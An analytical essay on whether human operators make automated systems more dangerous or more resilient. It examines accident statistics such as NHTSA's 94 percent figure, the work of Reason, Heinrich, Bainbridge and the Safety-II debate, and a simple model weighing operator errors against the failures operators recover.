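# Human Operators as a Hazard and as a Source of Resilience in Automated Systems

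## The dispute and where it came from

Automated systems still have operators, the people who run or supervise them as they work. A pilot watches the autopilot, a nurse sets the infusion pump, and an on-call engineer gets up at night when a data centre raises an alarm. After an accident, investigators very often find that an operator made a mistake. *State of science* (Read, Shorrock and colleagues, 2021), a review of sixty years of research on human error, reports that safety-critical industries commonly attribute 50 to 90 percent of their accidents to human failure. If that figure is right, does removing the human make the system safer?

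On the hazard view, operator error is the main risk, and safety improves as the operator's role shrinks. On the resource view, operators are the main source of adaptation when events don't go to plan, so removing them also removes safety that nobody has measured. The two views lead to opposite conclusions about whether to keep a person in the loop, and more people have to decide this now that AI does work once done by operators.

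The dispute depends largely on what people mean by "error". A human error is an action or omission that someone judges, usually afterwards, to have departed from what was intended or required. Read and colleagues trace the word to the Latin *errorem*, a wandering, and point out that calling something a deviation requires first deciding what the correct path was. The people who decide are usually investigators, courts or journalists, who already know the outcome.

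### Uber's case for the pilotless air taxi

One of the plainest statements of the hazard view came from the ride-hailing company Uber. Its *Fast-Forwarding to a Future of On-Demand Urban Air Transportation* (2016) proposed carrying commuters over city traffic in small electric aircraft that would take off vertically. Uber wanted them to be twice as safe as driving, with a target of 0.3 deaths per 100 million passenger miles. The nearest existing services, American air taxis and commuter flights, had a rate of about 1.2, twice that of cars. Uber reported that about half of those deaths had happened in Alaska through pilot error, by which it meant flying a working aircraft into the ground, colliding in mid-air or losing control. It argued that fairly simple automation could prevent such accidents, and that pilot aids would grow over time into full autonomy. It concluded that companies that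 wanted the "safest possible operational state" would want full autonomy as quickly as possible.

The Alaskan crashes are weaker support for this than they look. According to Uber, most of the area had no radar coverage, air traffic control did not work in real time, and the weather often differed from the forecast. Uber calculated that flying only in cities, with live weather data and live traffic control, would be enough to bring the death rate level with driving. That is one of the two halvings it needed, and it does not require removing the pilot. The crashes are good evidence that pilots with poor information fly into mountains, but not much evidence about how an aircraft without a pilot would manage on the same information.

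Uber expected its first aircraft to carry a pilot, so that the service could build up statistical proof for the Federal Aviation Administration, the US regulator. In the near term, it wanted the pilot to be able to overpower the automation at any moment. Its later requirements for aircraft makers still included room for one pilot and four riders. In the mature service, the pilot would move to a "bunker" on the ground and look after several aircraft, so "full autonomy" here still involves human operators, but fewer of them and further from the aircraft.

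A team led from NASA's Langley Research Center objected to the inference, although NASA had signed an agreement to explore the idea with Uber. In *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*, Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues (2019) wrote that Uber had presupposed that pilots make flying less safe. The aviation industry collects extensive data on errors and failures but very little on how crews keep ordinary flights out of trouble. They argued that without the missing data, any estimate of how safe an autonomous aircraft will be is incomplete and suspect. That seems right, but without that data nobody has shown that pilots contribute a lot to safety either.

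### Reason's hazard and hero

James Reason, a psychologist at the University of Manchester, had presented the two pictures together eight years before Uber's plan, in the opening chapter of *The Human Contribution* (2008), subtitled "Hazard and Hero". The hazard is the person whose unsafe acts play a part in most catastrophic breakdowns. The hero is the person whose adaptations and compensations rescue a troubled system that is close to disaster. Reason considered the hero relatively little studied.

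Reason was a slightly surprising advocate for heroes, having done as much as anyone to draw attention away from individuals. Reason's *Human error* (2000) separated active failures, the unsafe acts of people in direct contact with a system, from latent conditions, the weaknesses that design, management or maintenance leave in a system and that do harm only when something else goes wrong. Examples of latent conditions are understaffing, alarms that nobody trusts and procedures that nobody can follow. Reason pictured a system's defences as slices of Swiss cheese with holes that keep opening, shutting and moving. An accident happens when the holes in many slices briefly line up, and in nearly all accidents both active failures and latent conditions have made the holes.

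By 2008 Reason suspected that this way of thinking had gone too far. According to AeroSafety World's *Personal Qualities Make the ‘System’ Work* (2009), a review of the book, he worried that front-line workers, who can rarely change the system quickly, would learn helplessness if they heard only that the system determines everything. To counter this, he collected accounts of rescues. In 1982, for example, volcanic ash stopped all four engines of a British Airways Boeing 747, and the crew restarted them and landed at Jakarta.

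A save is an event in which someone or something stops a developing failure from becoming an accident, or limits its harm. Machines make saves too. Uber cited an automatic system that steers F-16 fighters away from the ground and has saved pilots' lives. Human saves can depend on luck. When an Air Canada Boeing 767 ran out of fuel, its captain happened to be a skilled glider pilot and its co-pilot had flown from the disused airfield where they landed. Reason put the odds of that pairing at almost infinitesimally small, which makes it a poor basis for design. But he attributed the qualities behind most rescues to the organisations concerned, which had selected, trained and supported the people who showed them.

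### Heinrich's 88 percent

The hazard view is much older than air taxis. In 1931 Herbert William Heinrich, of the Travelers Insurance Company, published *Industrial Accident Prevention*, in which he attributed 88 percent of industrial accidents to unsafe acts, 10 percent to unsafe mechanical or physical conditions, and 2 percent to unpreventable causes. Later researchers could not find Heinrich's files, so *Reviewing Heinrich* (Manuele, 2011) relied on the book's four editions. Heinrich had used about 75,000 cases, 12,000 from closed insurance claims and 63,000 from plant owners' records. He attributed each case to either a person or a mechanical condition, never to both.

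Much of the result comes from that rule. When Pennsylvania counted causes in 91,773 cases in 1953 and allowed more than one per accident, hazardous conditions figured in 92 percent of the nonfatal injuries and unsafe acts in 93 percent. The underlying records were also doubtful. Manuele, a safety consultant, had read more than 1,700 incident reports by supervisors and investigation teams and found the information on causes inadequate in roughly four out of five. Insurance claims rarely had a place to record causes.

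Heinrich, in *Relation of Accident Statistics to Industrial Accident Prevention*, held that the purpose of statistics should determine their form, and his purpose was prevention. He advised employers to stop their analysis at the first proximate and most easily prevented cause. On that reading, the 88 percent is better evidence of where employers could most readily intervene than of what caused the accidents. His eighth axiom, quoted in Safety+Health's *Examining the foundation*, is that management has the best opportunity to prevent accidents and the responsibility for doing so. Busch (2019), in *Heinrich's Local Rationality*, a thesis at Lund University, concludes that modern critics often attribute claims to Heinrich that his writings do not support, partly because a new movement needed a villain. Manuele offers a believable reason why the 88 percent nevertheless lasted: retraining a worker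 is easier than correcting the system the worker is in.

### Pilot errors that began in the cockpit

During the Second World War, American military psychologists came to interpret unsafe acts differently. Pilots landing the Boeing B-17 bomber kept retracting the wheels when they meant to move the flaps. Alphonse Chapanis, who joined the Army Air Force's Aero Medical Laboratory in 1942, saw that the controls for the two were identical and next to each other. He put a small rubber wheel on the landing-gear lever and a wedge on the flap lever so that a busy pilot could tell them apart by touch.

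Paul Fitts, who arrived in July 1945 to help form the laboratory's psychology branch, and his colleague Richard Jones expanded this kind of investigation into a survey. According to The Mobility Forum's *How Psychologists Helped Make Today's Planes Safer* (2022), they used interviews and written reports to collect 460 errors in operating aircraft controls. Fitts and Jones put the phrase "pilot error" in quotation marks. They found that practically all pilots sometimes made such errors, whatever their experience or skill, and that better design and placement of the controls could substantially reduce the number.

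Fitts and Jones's companion report, *Psychological Aspects of Instrument Display* (1947), examined 270 errors in reading instruments. Pilots anonymously described a mistake they had made or had seen someone else make. The most common, at 13 percent of the total, was misreading the altimeter by 1,000 feet. Again no group of pilots was immune, and again Fitts and Jones thought that proper design should eliminate most of the errors, after much more research. A newspaper story headlined *Pilot Error Causes Most Air Crashes*, apparently about the study of controls, reported that half of the errors consisted of operating the wrong control.

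These reports are strong evidence that particular designs produce particular mistakes. The pattern also appears outside aviation. *Fitts and Jones' Analysis of Pilot Error* (1989) adapted the questions for car drivers and computer users and found very similar control errors in both groups. But Fitts and Jones collected accounts of errors, not a sample of crashes, and they had no count of the times when pilots read the altimeter correctly, so their reports cannot show what share of accidents came from bad design. The reports also do not show whether the better remedy is to redesign the controls or to remove the pilot.

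### From error to resilience

Accident investigators looked mainly for broken equipment until the 1970s, when they began to study human error seriously after disasters such as the collision of two airliners at Tenerife and the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Read and colleagues recount that in 1983 David Woods called on researchers to examine the designs that induced errors, and Erik Hollnagel questioned whether human error existed as a phenomenon. The same year, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation leaves operators with the tasks that designers could not work out how to automate.

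Other researchers, mostly at Berkeley and the University of Michigan, studied nuclear aircraft carriers, air traffic control centres and nuclear power plants because dangerous work rarely went wrong there. Reason drew on their work for the idea that reliability is "a dynamic non-event". People preserve safety by adjusting in time, and nobody notices because nothing happens.

Resilience engineering, a movement of the 2000s, built on this. Resilience is a system's ability to keep working through expected and unexpected disturbances by adjusting how it functions. It depends on adaptive capacity, the ability to change what one does when events depart from the plan. Hollnagel endorsed Reason's 2008 book and called people "an indispensable resource for safety". He later coined the names Safety-I, which defines safety by what goes wrong, and Safety-II, which defines it by what goes right. His claim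 about people goes further than Reason, who wanted a balance between the two views of people, and further than the definition of resilience, which does not mention people. A machine that adjusted well enough would meet that definition, but whether any machine does is an empirical question.

### Three questions that get merged

Arguments from accident figures tend to confuse who acted last before the accident, who could have prevented it, and what would happen with nobody there. A fatal accident that Manuele describes helps to distinguish them. An industrial process gave off a colourless, odourless toxic gas in an enclosed area. The gas detectors and alarms had been deteriorating for years. An auditor had recommended replacing them, but managers decided against it and cut the maintenance staff by a third. Supervisors let people go in without the gas test that the procedure required. One day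 the detectors and alarms failed, and an employee who went in without testing died.

Because the employee acted last, an investigator filling in a form with room for one cause would record an unsafe act. In 2003, the board that investigated the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia* complained that too many investigations stop there, and that the organisation then retrains or replaces the individual and believes the problem is solved.

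The employee could have prevented the death, and so could the supervisors and the managers who kept the old alarms. Several people may have been able to prevent the same accident, which is how Pennsylvania could find two causes that were each present in more than nine out of ten cases.

If the room had been empty, no one would have died there, but the gas would have kept leaking. The case also contains no information about other days, when employees may have spotted faults before they became serious. To judge how removing the employees would affect the whole plant, we would need to know which faults they caught and how many of those a machine would have caught in their place.

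Suppose a system has 100 accidents a year, and operator error contributes to 80 of them. Suppose its operators also stop 1,000 developing failures a year, which nobody records. If a machine that makes none of the operators' errors replaces them, at best 20 of the old accidents remain, plus any failures the machine doesn't stop. If it stops 95 percent of the 1,000 failures, 50 get through and the total falls to 70. If it stops 90 percent, 100 get through and the total rises to 120. Operator error contributed to 80 percent of the original accidents in both cases, so that figure alone can't show whether removing operators would improve safety. Removal improves safety only if the operator-caused accidents it avoids outnumber the failures that operators would have stopped but the machine does not, plus any new accidents the machine causes. A high percentage also doesn't mean that operators have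 become worse at their jobs. The ILO Encyclopaedia's *Accident Prevention* chapter observes that as machinery grows more reliable, human error accounts for a larger share of a smaller number of accidents.

Each kind of evidence on these questions has different limits. Accident statistics mostly record who acted last, because investigators work backwards from the crash. Observers of routine operations can see operators adjust and correct, but can seldom tell what would have happened otherwise. Famous rescues show that a person can sometimes do what no designer planned for, but they became famous because they worked, and they need to be weighed against cases where the operator did the harm and a colleague or a machine stopped it. Simulator studies allow a fairer comparison, because researchers can give a full crew and a smaller one the same emergency, but they cover only emergencies that somebody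 thought to simulate. Vehicles with no operator on board come closest to a direct test of what happens without one. However, their owners choose where they run, and many have remote assistance, meaning that a person elsewhere helps when the vehicle requests guidance. Studies of overrides, in which a person decides to act against an automated recommendation, can establish which was right when the two disagreed, but not what either would miss alone. Reports from work that AI agents now do are the most relevant to current decisions, but they cover the shortest period.

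## Theories of why operators cause accidents and why they prevent them

### Designing hazards out

The hazard view draws on an old rule of safety engineering that removing a hazard works better than training people to cope with it. A hazard is a system state that can lead to harm. The US Department of Defense standard *MIL-STD-882C* applies this rule by ranking low-risk design first, then safety devices, then warning devices, and finally procedures and training. *System Safety Precedence*, a page in AcqNotes' guide to American defence purchasing, calls procedures and training the riskiest option because people make mistakes and trained people leave. For the two most serious classes of hazard, engineers need a waiver to rely on a written warning alone.

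A hospital patient may have separate tubes for medicine, oxygen and liquid food. Nurses can learn to check each connection, but over thousands of patients somebody will eventually join the wrong two. In *Safety-III*, the MIT safety engineer Leveson (2026) prefers connectors that physically don't fit the wrong tube. These prevent the mistake, though universal connectors are cheaper and more convenient.

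In human reliability analysis, one of the methods in the review by Read and colleagues, analysts assign each of the operator's tasks an error probability, which is the expected number of errors divided by the number of chances to make one. They adjust this probability for conditions such as time pressure or a confusing display, then combine it with the failure rates of the equipment. Suppose an operator has to take three steps after an alarm and gets each one wrong once in 1,000 times. If the errors are independent, about 3 alarms in 1,000 end with at least one mistake. A colleague who checks the work and catches nine mistakes in ten reduces that to about 3 in 10,000. A device that makes the wrong steps impossible reduces it to zero as long as the device works.

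This is a good argument for better connectors, but it doesn't show that operators should be removed. A connector that fits only one tube prevents one kind of mistake, and the nurse is still there to notice if the patient stops breathing. Removing the nurse would prevent all of the nurse's mistakes, but the nurse would no longer be there to catch such problems. The engineering rule therefore supports the hazard view only if operators prevent few accidents, or if a machine would prevent about as many.

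Human reliability analysis is not well suited to testing that premise, because an analyst can credit operators only with the recoveries he or she has thought to list. The Air Canada captain who ran out of fuel lost height before the runway by side-slipping, a technique from gliding. An analyst would probably not have listed this, since the official inquiry thought it unlikely that Boeing or the airline had ever imagined anyone doing it with a wide-bodied jet, according to Reason's article in Flight Safety Australia (2001).

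### What automation leaves to the operator

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) mostly concerns industrial process plants, with some examples from aircraft. Bainbridge described designers who consider operators unreliable and try to eliminate them. She pointed out that designers make errors too, which can be a major source of trouble once the plant is running. People who had collected figures on these errors were reluctant to publish them because the figures were hard to interpret.

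The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body, identified 387 root causes in 180 significant events reported in 1983 and 1984. Reason (1990), in *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems*, attributed at least 92 percent of these causes to people, including those who designed and manufactured the equipment. Operators initiated only about 8 percent. Most of the causes came from maintenance work or managers' decisions, which would continue if the operators were removed. An automated plant would therefore very probably still have accidents, although we can't estimate how many from these figures.

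Bainbridge's better-known irony concerns the tasks left to the operator, usually watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails. Taking over requires skill, which fades without practice. An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new output level with a few small adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshoots and corrects repeatedly. Bainbridge argued that after months of watching, an experienced operator may have become an inexperienced one, and has to take over just when something unusual is wrong and the job requires more skill than normal.

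Operators also need to know what the process has been doing. Bainbridge reported that people who controlled plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to take over suddenly from a machine doesn't have time to do this.

Monitoring is no easier, since experiments on vigilance had found that even highly motivated people can't sustain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Designers can add an alarm, but then somebody has to notice when it stops working. Making operators record readings may not help, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. If the computer makes decisions faster than a person can, and uses more factors, nobody can check them in real time. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, in which operators rarely have to step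 in, may need the most spending on operator training.

This argument shows that automation can make operators worse at rescuing systems, not that they are good at it. That is a reason to be wary of designs that automate most of a job and expect a person to handle the rest. Someone who holds the hazard view could accept all of this and conclude that designers should automate the rest too. Bainbridge herself thought that failures developing within seconds need a reliable automatic response, and that nobody should build the plant if engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

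*The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) extends the argument from automation to training, procedures and design, each of which can worsen the problem it was meant to solve. The blog post *AI and the ironies of automation* applies the argument to AI agents that do office work while a person monitors them.

### Adjustments that keep systems safe

In the Flight Safety Australia article, Reason observed that managers of hazardous systems, many of them engineers, treat human unreliability as unwanted variation. They try to make people more consistent by writing procedures and buying automation. But people also vary what they do to keep up with changing events, and this protects the system. Managers who constrain this variability therefore weaken one of the system's most important safeguards. Reason called this the variability paradox.

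His best evidence came from surgery on newborn babies whose two main arteries were attached to the wrong sides of the heart. An observer watched 165 operations by 21 surgeons at 16 British hospitals. On average, seven things went wrong per operation, one of them life-threatening, and the surgical team's own errors caused nearly all of them. The teams compensated for more than half of the life-threatening events, and in those operations the baby's risk of death was no higher than usual. They compensated for only a fifth of the minor events, and as these accumulated, the team became less likely to cope with a life-threatening one.

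These results support both views of the operator. The teams caused nearly all of the problems and also recovered from many of the worst ones, but their ability to recover was limited and declined during the operation. Counting only the rescues would have made the teams look better than they were, because they were mostly rescuing babies from their own mistakes.

Useful adjustments need not be dramatic. *Individual and Collective Mindfulness*, a chapter of Reason's 2008 book, describes a surgeon who learned before operating on a baby that it had a rare arrangement of arteries, which he had never successfully repaired. Although the profession expected a good consultant to cope with anything, he asked a colleague with a better record to operate, and the operation succeeded. Reason's source, the observer Jane Carthey, conceded that the first surgeon might have managed it, so we can't know whether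 the baby would have died otherwise.

Hollnagel generalises from such adjustments in Safety-II, arguing that work succeeds and fails in basically the same way. People adjust what they do to the conditions they find, which usually works and occasionally doesn't. He therefore wants investigators to understand how a job normally goes right before they ask why it went wrong. In his comparison of the two approaches, which Leveson reprints, Safety-I treats people mainly as a liability and variation as harmful. Safety-II treats people as a resource the system needs for flexibility, and variation as inevitable and useful, though managers should still monitor it. They can do so with his Functional Resonance Analysis Method, in which an analyst maps the functions in a piece of work, considers how each varies and how the variations could combine, and looks for ways to damp the harmful combinations and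 strengthen the helpful ones.

David Woods, who developed resilience engineering with Hollnagel and others, has tried to define adaptive capacity more precisely. In 2015 he separated four meanings of resilience, which are summarised in *The Emperor has no clothes* (Cooper, 2020). The first two are recovering after a shock and being robust. The third, "graceful extensibility", is the ability to stretch when a surprise pushes the system past its limits, where a brittle system would break. The fourth is the ability to keep adapting to new surprises as conditions change. For example, a backup generator makes a hospital robust against power cuts. If a flood stops the generator and staff keep patients alive by pumping air into their lungs by hand, they are extending what the hospital can do beyond what its designers prepared for.

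The view of operators as a resource is most plausible for unforeseen events, because designers can't write a response to them in advance, although a machine might still cope with one.

### Critics of Safety-II

Leveson (2020), in *Safety III*, objected that hardly anyone practises Safety-I. In forty years of safety engineering, she had not come across an industry that mainly waited for accidents and then reacted. Hospitals, for example, sterilise instruments before anyone gets an infection. In her experience, engineers don't generally regard people as a liability either, since they keep operators in systems to deal with the unexpected. Haavik (2021), in *Debates and politics in safety science*, confirms that the label "Safety-I" came from Hollnagel and that people outside the Safety-II community rarely use it. In health care, Lawton (2018), in *It Ain't What You Do (But the Way That You Do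 It)*, argued that managers had not always kept to Safety-I's original systems thinking, and that this was no reason to dismiss the approach. Leveson seems to be right about engineering practice, but some people do hold the view of operators that Hollnagel attributes to Safety-I, as Uber's argument for the pilotless air taxi shows.

Her second and more damaging objection is that people can't learn where the limits of safe behaviour lie by studying days when nothing went wrong. Leveson describes a nurse who had never given a particular medication before surgery, and no patient had suffered for it. The hospital then began doing a new kind of operation for which patients needed the medication. Nobody told the nurse, the doctor was unsure whose job it was to give it, and the medication was missed three times before an investigation explained why. Anyone who had studied the nurse's work before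 the change would have recorded a practice that went right every time.

Leveson also argued that operators can rescue a system only if its design lets them find out that something is wrong, get accurate information in time, and act on it. At the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan, the tsunami flooded electrical equipment in the basement, and the trained operators lost their information and the means to respond. Leveson considers it similarly unrealistic to expect hospital staff to adapt to a loss of power. She replied to the idea of encouraging good variation and damping bad variation by arguing that if designers could always tell them apart, they could automate the choice and would not need operators.

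According to the blog post *Safe by design?* (2020), Leveson considers it dangerous to depend on human adaptation, while resilience engineers consider it inevitable because complex systems are messy. Both can be true. Leveson isn't defending the hazard view, since she accepts that designers can't foresee everything and wants systems that give people room to respond. *What Safety-II Isn't* answers the charge that Safety-II neglects failure by maintaining that it covers all outcomes, including accidents. But Haavik notes a further criticism, that Safety-II turns back into Safety-I once someone defines success precisely. For example, an airline's definition of a successful flight would have to include not crashing.

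Cooper, a safety consultant, objected that Safety-II and related approaches are untested. He found no peer-reviewed evidence that they reduce accidents or injuries. Builders in Australia had been measuring positive safety activities since 1994, yet researchers had rarely found a reliable link between those measures and actual safety. Cooper also thought it was a mistake to concentrate on what goes right, even if that is 99.9 percent of what happens. If 99.9 percent of the 125 million American workers had survived 2019, 125,000 would have died, compared with the roughly 5,300 who actually died from injuries at work that year.

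Cooper is right to ask for the missing field trials, but they would test a way of managing safety, not whether operators prevent accidents. Operators could be excellent even if the management programme were useless. The 99.9 percent argument applies equally to machines, and a machine that succeeds 999 times in 1,000 may still be far too dangerous for the job.

Deep-sea fishing is harder to reconcile with the variability paradox. Skippers decide alone and keep fishing in worse and worse conditions. Cooper cites research in which fatal accident rates halved where formal safety structures were in place. Even if other differences between the fleets explain part of that, constraining people's behaviour can evidently prevent more harm than it causes. But the boats with formal structures still had skippers, so the comparison supports restricting operators more than removing them.

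### A simple model of removing the operator

A small model turns the earlier comparison, between the accidents that removal avoids and the rescues it loses, into a formula. With an operator, the accident rate is

E + T(1 − s)

Here E is the rate of accidents that the operator starts. T is the rate of troubles that begin some other way and become accidents if nobody acts, and s is the share of them that the operator recovers, with whatever automatic help is available. Without an operator, the rate is

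A + T(1 − a)

where A is the rate of accidents that the automation starts and a is the share of troubles it recovers alone. Subtracting the second expression from the first shows that removal makes the system safer only if

E − A > T(s − a)

People who hold the hazard view expect the left side to be larger, and people who hold the resource view expect the opposite.

At a hypothetical airline, pilots cause one accident per million flights and recover from 99 percent of the 50 problems they face in those flights. Automation would cause 0.2 accidents per million flights.

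| Case | Accidents started by pilot or automation | Troubles not recovered | Total per million flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots stay, s = 0.99 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Pilots removed, a = 0.95 | 0.2 | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| Pilots removed, a = 0.99 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

With the pilots on board, human error starts 67 percent of the accidents. Removing the pilots nearly doubles the accident rate if the automation recovers 95 percent of troubles, and more than halves it if the automation recovers 99 percent. The rate stays the same if the automation recovers 97.4 percent. As in the earlier example, the share of accidents that human error starts with pilots on board is the same in both cases.

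That share can even mislead, because it rises as pilots get better at rescuing flights, making the remaining accidents look more like their fault. If the pilots recovered 99.9 percent of troubles, total accidents would fall from 1.5 to 1.05, but the share that human error started would rise from 67 to 95 percent.

Accident records also leave out the troubles that someone recovered. Suppose a second airline has 5 troubles per million flights instead of 50, and its pilots recover 90 percent of them. Like the first airline, it has 0.5 unrecovered troubles and 1.5 accidents per million flights, with 67 percent of the accidents attributed to human error. If both airlines install the automation that recovers 95 percent of troubles, the first airline's accident rate rises to 2.7 and the second's falls to 0.45. Nobody could have predicted this difference from their accident records, which were identical.

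Measuring *a* directly takes millions of flights. At 50 troubles per million flights, 200 troubles would take four million flights to accumulate. Automation that recovers from 95 percent of them would fail about ten times, and automation that recovers from 99 percent would fail about twice.

The model leaves out differences in accident severity and treats T as unchanged when the operator is removed. The second assumption may not hold. In the heart operations, nearly all of the troubles came from the surgical team, so replacing the team with a machine would have removed them. Estimates of T and s based on counts of rescues should therefore exclude those in which operators recovered from their own mistakes. Otherwise the operators get credit for solving problems that would not have occurred without them.

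The share of troubles that operators recover can also change if the operators stay. Suppose the first airline gives its pilots better controls, which halve the accidents they start, and earlier warnings, which raise their recovery rate to 99.5 percent. The total falls to 0.75, almost as low as in the better of the two removal cases. Now suppose the airline instead halves the pilots' accidents by automating most of the flying, but their skills fade, as Bainbridge predicted, until they and the automation together recover only 96 percent of troubles. The total then rises to 2.5.

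## Accident statistics that blame human error

People who blame operators most often quote human-error figures of 94 percent for American car crashes, 70 to 80 percent for aviation accidents and about 80 percent for accidents at sea. People have dropped qualifications from all three figures while repeating them, and the counting rules explain much of why the figures are so high.

### The 94 percent of car crashes

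The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety agency, sent researchers to the scenes of 5,470 crashes between July 2005 and December 2007. The crashes involved cars and other light vehicles, and in each, at least one vehicle needed towing and someone called emergency medical services. NHTSA weighted the sample to represent about 2.19 million crashes nationwide.

The researchers recorded what each vehicle was doing before the crash, the critical event that led to the first impact, the critical reason for that event, and any associated factors that may have made the crash more likely. The critical reason is the immediate reason for the critical event, and often the last failure in the chain. Researchers normally assigned only one per crash. If a driver enters a wet bend too fast on worn tyres and slides into the oncoming lane, the slide is the critical event,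 and the critical reason might be "too fast for the curve". The researchers could record the rain, the tyres and the shape of the bend as associated factors, but these would not affect the 94 percent figure.

NHTSA's *Critical Reasons for Crashes* (2015), a short summary by the statistician Santokh Singh, reports that researchers assigned the critical reason to a driver in 94 percent of crashes, to a vehicle in 2 percent and to the environment in 2 percent. The reason was unknown in the remaining 2 percent.

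| Driver's critical reason | Examples | Estimated crashes | Share of the drivers' total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition error | Inattention, distraction, not looking properly | 845,000 | 41% |
| Decision error | Driving too fast for conditions, misjudging a gap | 684,000 | 33% |
| Performance error | Overcompensating, poor directional control | 210,000 | 11% |
| Non-performance error | Falling asleep | 145,000 | 7% |
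| Other | | 162,000 | 8% |

Singh warned that the critical reason was "not intended to be interpreted as the cause of the crash", and that assigning it to drivers did not mean blaming them. The figures for vehicles are also weak, because the researchers only looked at the vehicles from outside, where they could spot a bald tyre but not most internal faults. Road design was the critical reason in an estimated 1,000 of the 2.19 million crashes, but this is weak evidence that road design hardly matters. A badly designed junction is there all day, so researchers looking for the last failure before a crash will nearly always find something more recent.

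### How the critical reason became the cause

NHTSA's own leaders soon ignored the warning. In January 2016 the agency's head, Mark Rosekind, said a human mistake was the critical factor in 94 percent of fatal crashes, according to FleetOwner's *The 94% number* (2016). Only a small share of the surveyed crashes can have been fatal, since the country had fewer than 45,000 road deaths a year.

In early 2017, the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Automated Vehicles* page tied 94 percent of crashes to "human choice", an odd description because the largest group of errors consisted of failures to notice something, which drivers rarely choose. Later that year, when announcing its automated vehicle policy, *Automated Driving Systems 2.0*, the department called human error the major factor in 94 percent of all fatal crashes and expected automation to reduce deaths by addressing this "root cause".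 According to Streetsblog's *The 94% Error* (2020), a senior NHTSA official told Congress in July 2017 that human choice and error caused over 90 percent of serious crashes. By December 2018, NHTSA's *Automated Vehicles for Safety* was presenting the 94 percent figure as the "critical and tragic fact" behind the case for automated vehicles.

Other people applied the figure more broadly than the survey allowed. *Safety Benefits*, a web page from the road-safety campaign My Car Does What, attributed about 94 percent of American road deaths in 2016 to human error, although the survey had ended nine years earlier. A Maine resident, arguing that vehicle inspections don't make roads safer, wrote to state legislators that drivers caused 94 percent of accidents and mechanical failure only 2 percent. The survey could not support this, since nobody had inspected the vehicles in detail.

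Jennifer Homendy, who chaired the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent agency that investigates US transport accidents, campaigned against the figure. In January 2022 she called NHTSA's continued use of it "dangerous", according to Transport Topics' *NTSB’s Homendy Calls DOT’s Serious Crash Stat Misleading*. In an interview for Streetsblog's *‘It Ain’t 94 Percent’* (2022), she complained that developers of automated vehicles had used NHTSA's page as proof that their cars would fix the problem. She also thought the figure excused planners, engineers and regulators who had failed to act. She accepted that road users' decisions explain some crashes, but offered no percentage of her own.

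NHTSA removed the 94 percent figure from its website within days of Homendy's complaint. Researchers did go to thousands of crashes, and their count is reasonable evidence of who made the last mistake, so Vice, a news outlet, had gone too far in calling the statistic "made up". Officials were wrong to use it to answer a different question.

NHTSA's page on automated vehicles still doesn't include the figure, but the reasoning behind it remains in use. NHTSA now presents automated driving systems as a way to remove the human driver from the "chain of events" before a crash. The driverless-truck company Aurora wrote in 2026 that road deaths were "overwhelmingly the result of human error".

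NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, argued in his January 2026 speech *Meet the Administrators* that the vast majority of road deaths involve poor decisions by drivers. His examples were not wearing a seat belt, in about half of deaths, and impaired driving and speeding, in about a third each. An automated car can't drive drunk, but its passengers can still leave their seat belts off. Not wearing a belt seldom causes a crash, though it makes dying in one more likely. In his March speech at the *National AV Safety Forum*, Morrison acknowledged that attentive and sober drivers solve countless problems on the road as they arise, which the crash survey does not count.

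### Aviation's 70 to 80 percent

The aviation figure has a longer chain of citations. Shappell and Wiegmann (2000) wrote in *The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System* that 70 to 80 percent of aviation accidents could be attributed "at least in part" to human error. They described this range as coming from estimates in the literature and cited their own 1996 paper. Wiegmann and Shappell (2001) gave the same range in *A Human Error Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* and cited three other works, one of them their own.

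Shappell and Wiegmann did not blame these accidents on pilots alone, and they criticised people who treated "human error" and "pilot error" as synonyms. Their classification system, based on Reason's latent and active failures, also covers supervisors and the organisation that employs the crew. For example, a company might cut its training budget, and a supervisor might then pair two inexperienced pilots for a night flight in bad weather. If they crash, human error will have contributed at three levels, and removing the pilots would deal with only one.

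*Human Error and Commercial Aviation Accidents* (Shappell, Detwiler and colleagues, 2006) later provided an actual count, using American records of accidents involving airlines, commuter flights and air taxis from 1990 to 2002. It found an error by the crew or a supervisor in 1,020 of 1,516 accidents, or about 67 percent, with the yearly share varying between 58 and 82 percent. The overall figure is slightly below the famous range, but close enough to suggest that the range fairly summarized what investigators were finding.

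The study counted any accident with at least one error, whatever else had gone wrong. It left out accidents with undetermined causes, which probably raised the percentage, as well as sabotage, suicide and other crimes. Commuter flights and air taxis accounted for 839 of the 1,020 accidents, so the result reflects small operators more than large airlines. Investigators also cited the physical environment, such as weather, darkness or terrain, in 58 percent of all the accidents, so the same records could be used to blame the environment for most of them.

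Supervisors and organisations hardly appear in these records. In the 2001 study, two raters classified the causes that the NTSB had listed for 119 accidents involving crew error. They found a supervisory or organisational cause in only 16 percent of the accidents. Wiegmann and Shappell suggested that such causes may matter less in commercial aviation than Reason's theory implies, or that investigators may rarely identify them. The raters were not allowed to add causes that the NTSB had missed, so the study could not show which explanation was right.

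The larger study had the same restriction. Its technology category covers confusing controls, like those Chapanis found in the B-17, and problems with displays and automation. Investigators had cited such problems in only 15 of the 1,020 accidents. Cockpits had improved since the war, but the count would also be low if investigators stopped at "pilot moved the wrong lever" and didn't examine the design of the controls.

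Wiegmann and Shappell thought the evidence for human error was poor. After a mechanical failure, investigators can examine the wreckage, run laboratory tests and build computer models. Evidence of human error is usually less tangible, and they called identifying its role in an accident "a tenuous practice at best". Homendy's own agency, the NTSB, seems to find human error nearly every time. Visual Expert, a website that criticises statistics on driver error, cites a 2009 study of 27 NTSB investigations, 26 of which attributed the cause to a person. If investigators find human error in almost every accident, the finding doesn't help much in choosing between remedies.

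### Shipping's 80 percent

A British research board reported in 1976 that human error caused 80 percent of accidents at sea, and one chain of citations leads back to that report through a 1997 paper. Other writers attribute 75 to 96 percent of these accidents to human error "at least in part", which is a weaker claim despite the higher upper figure.

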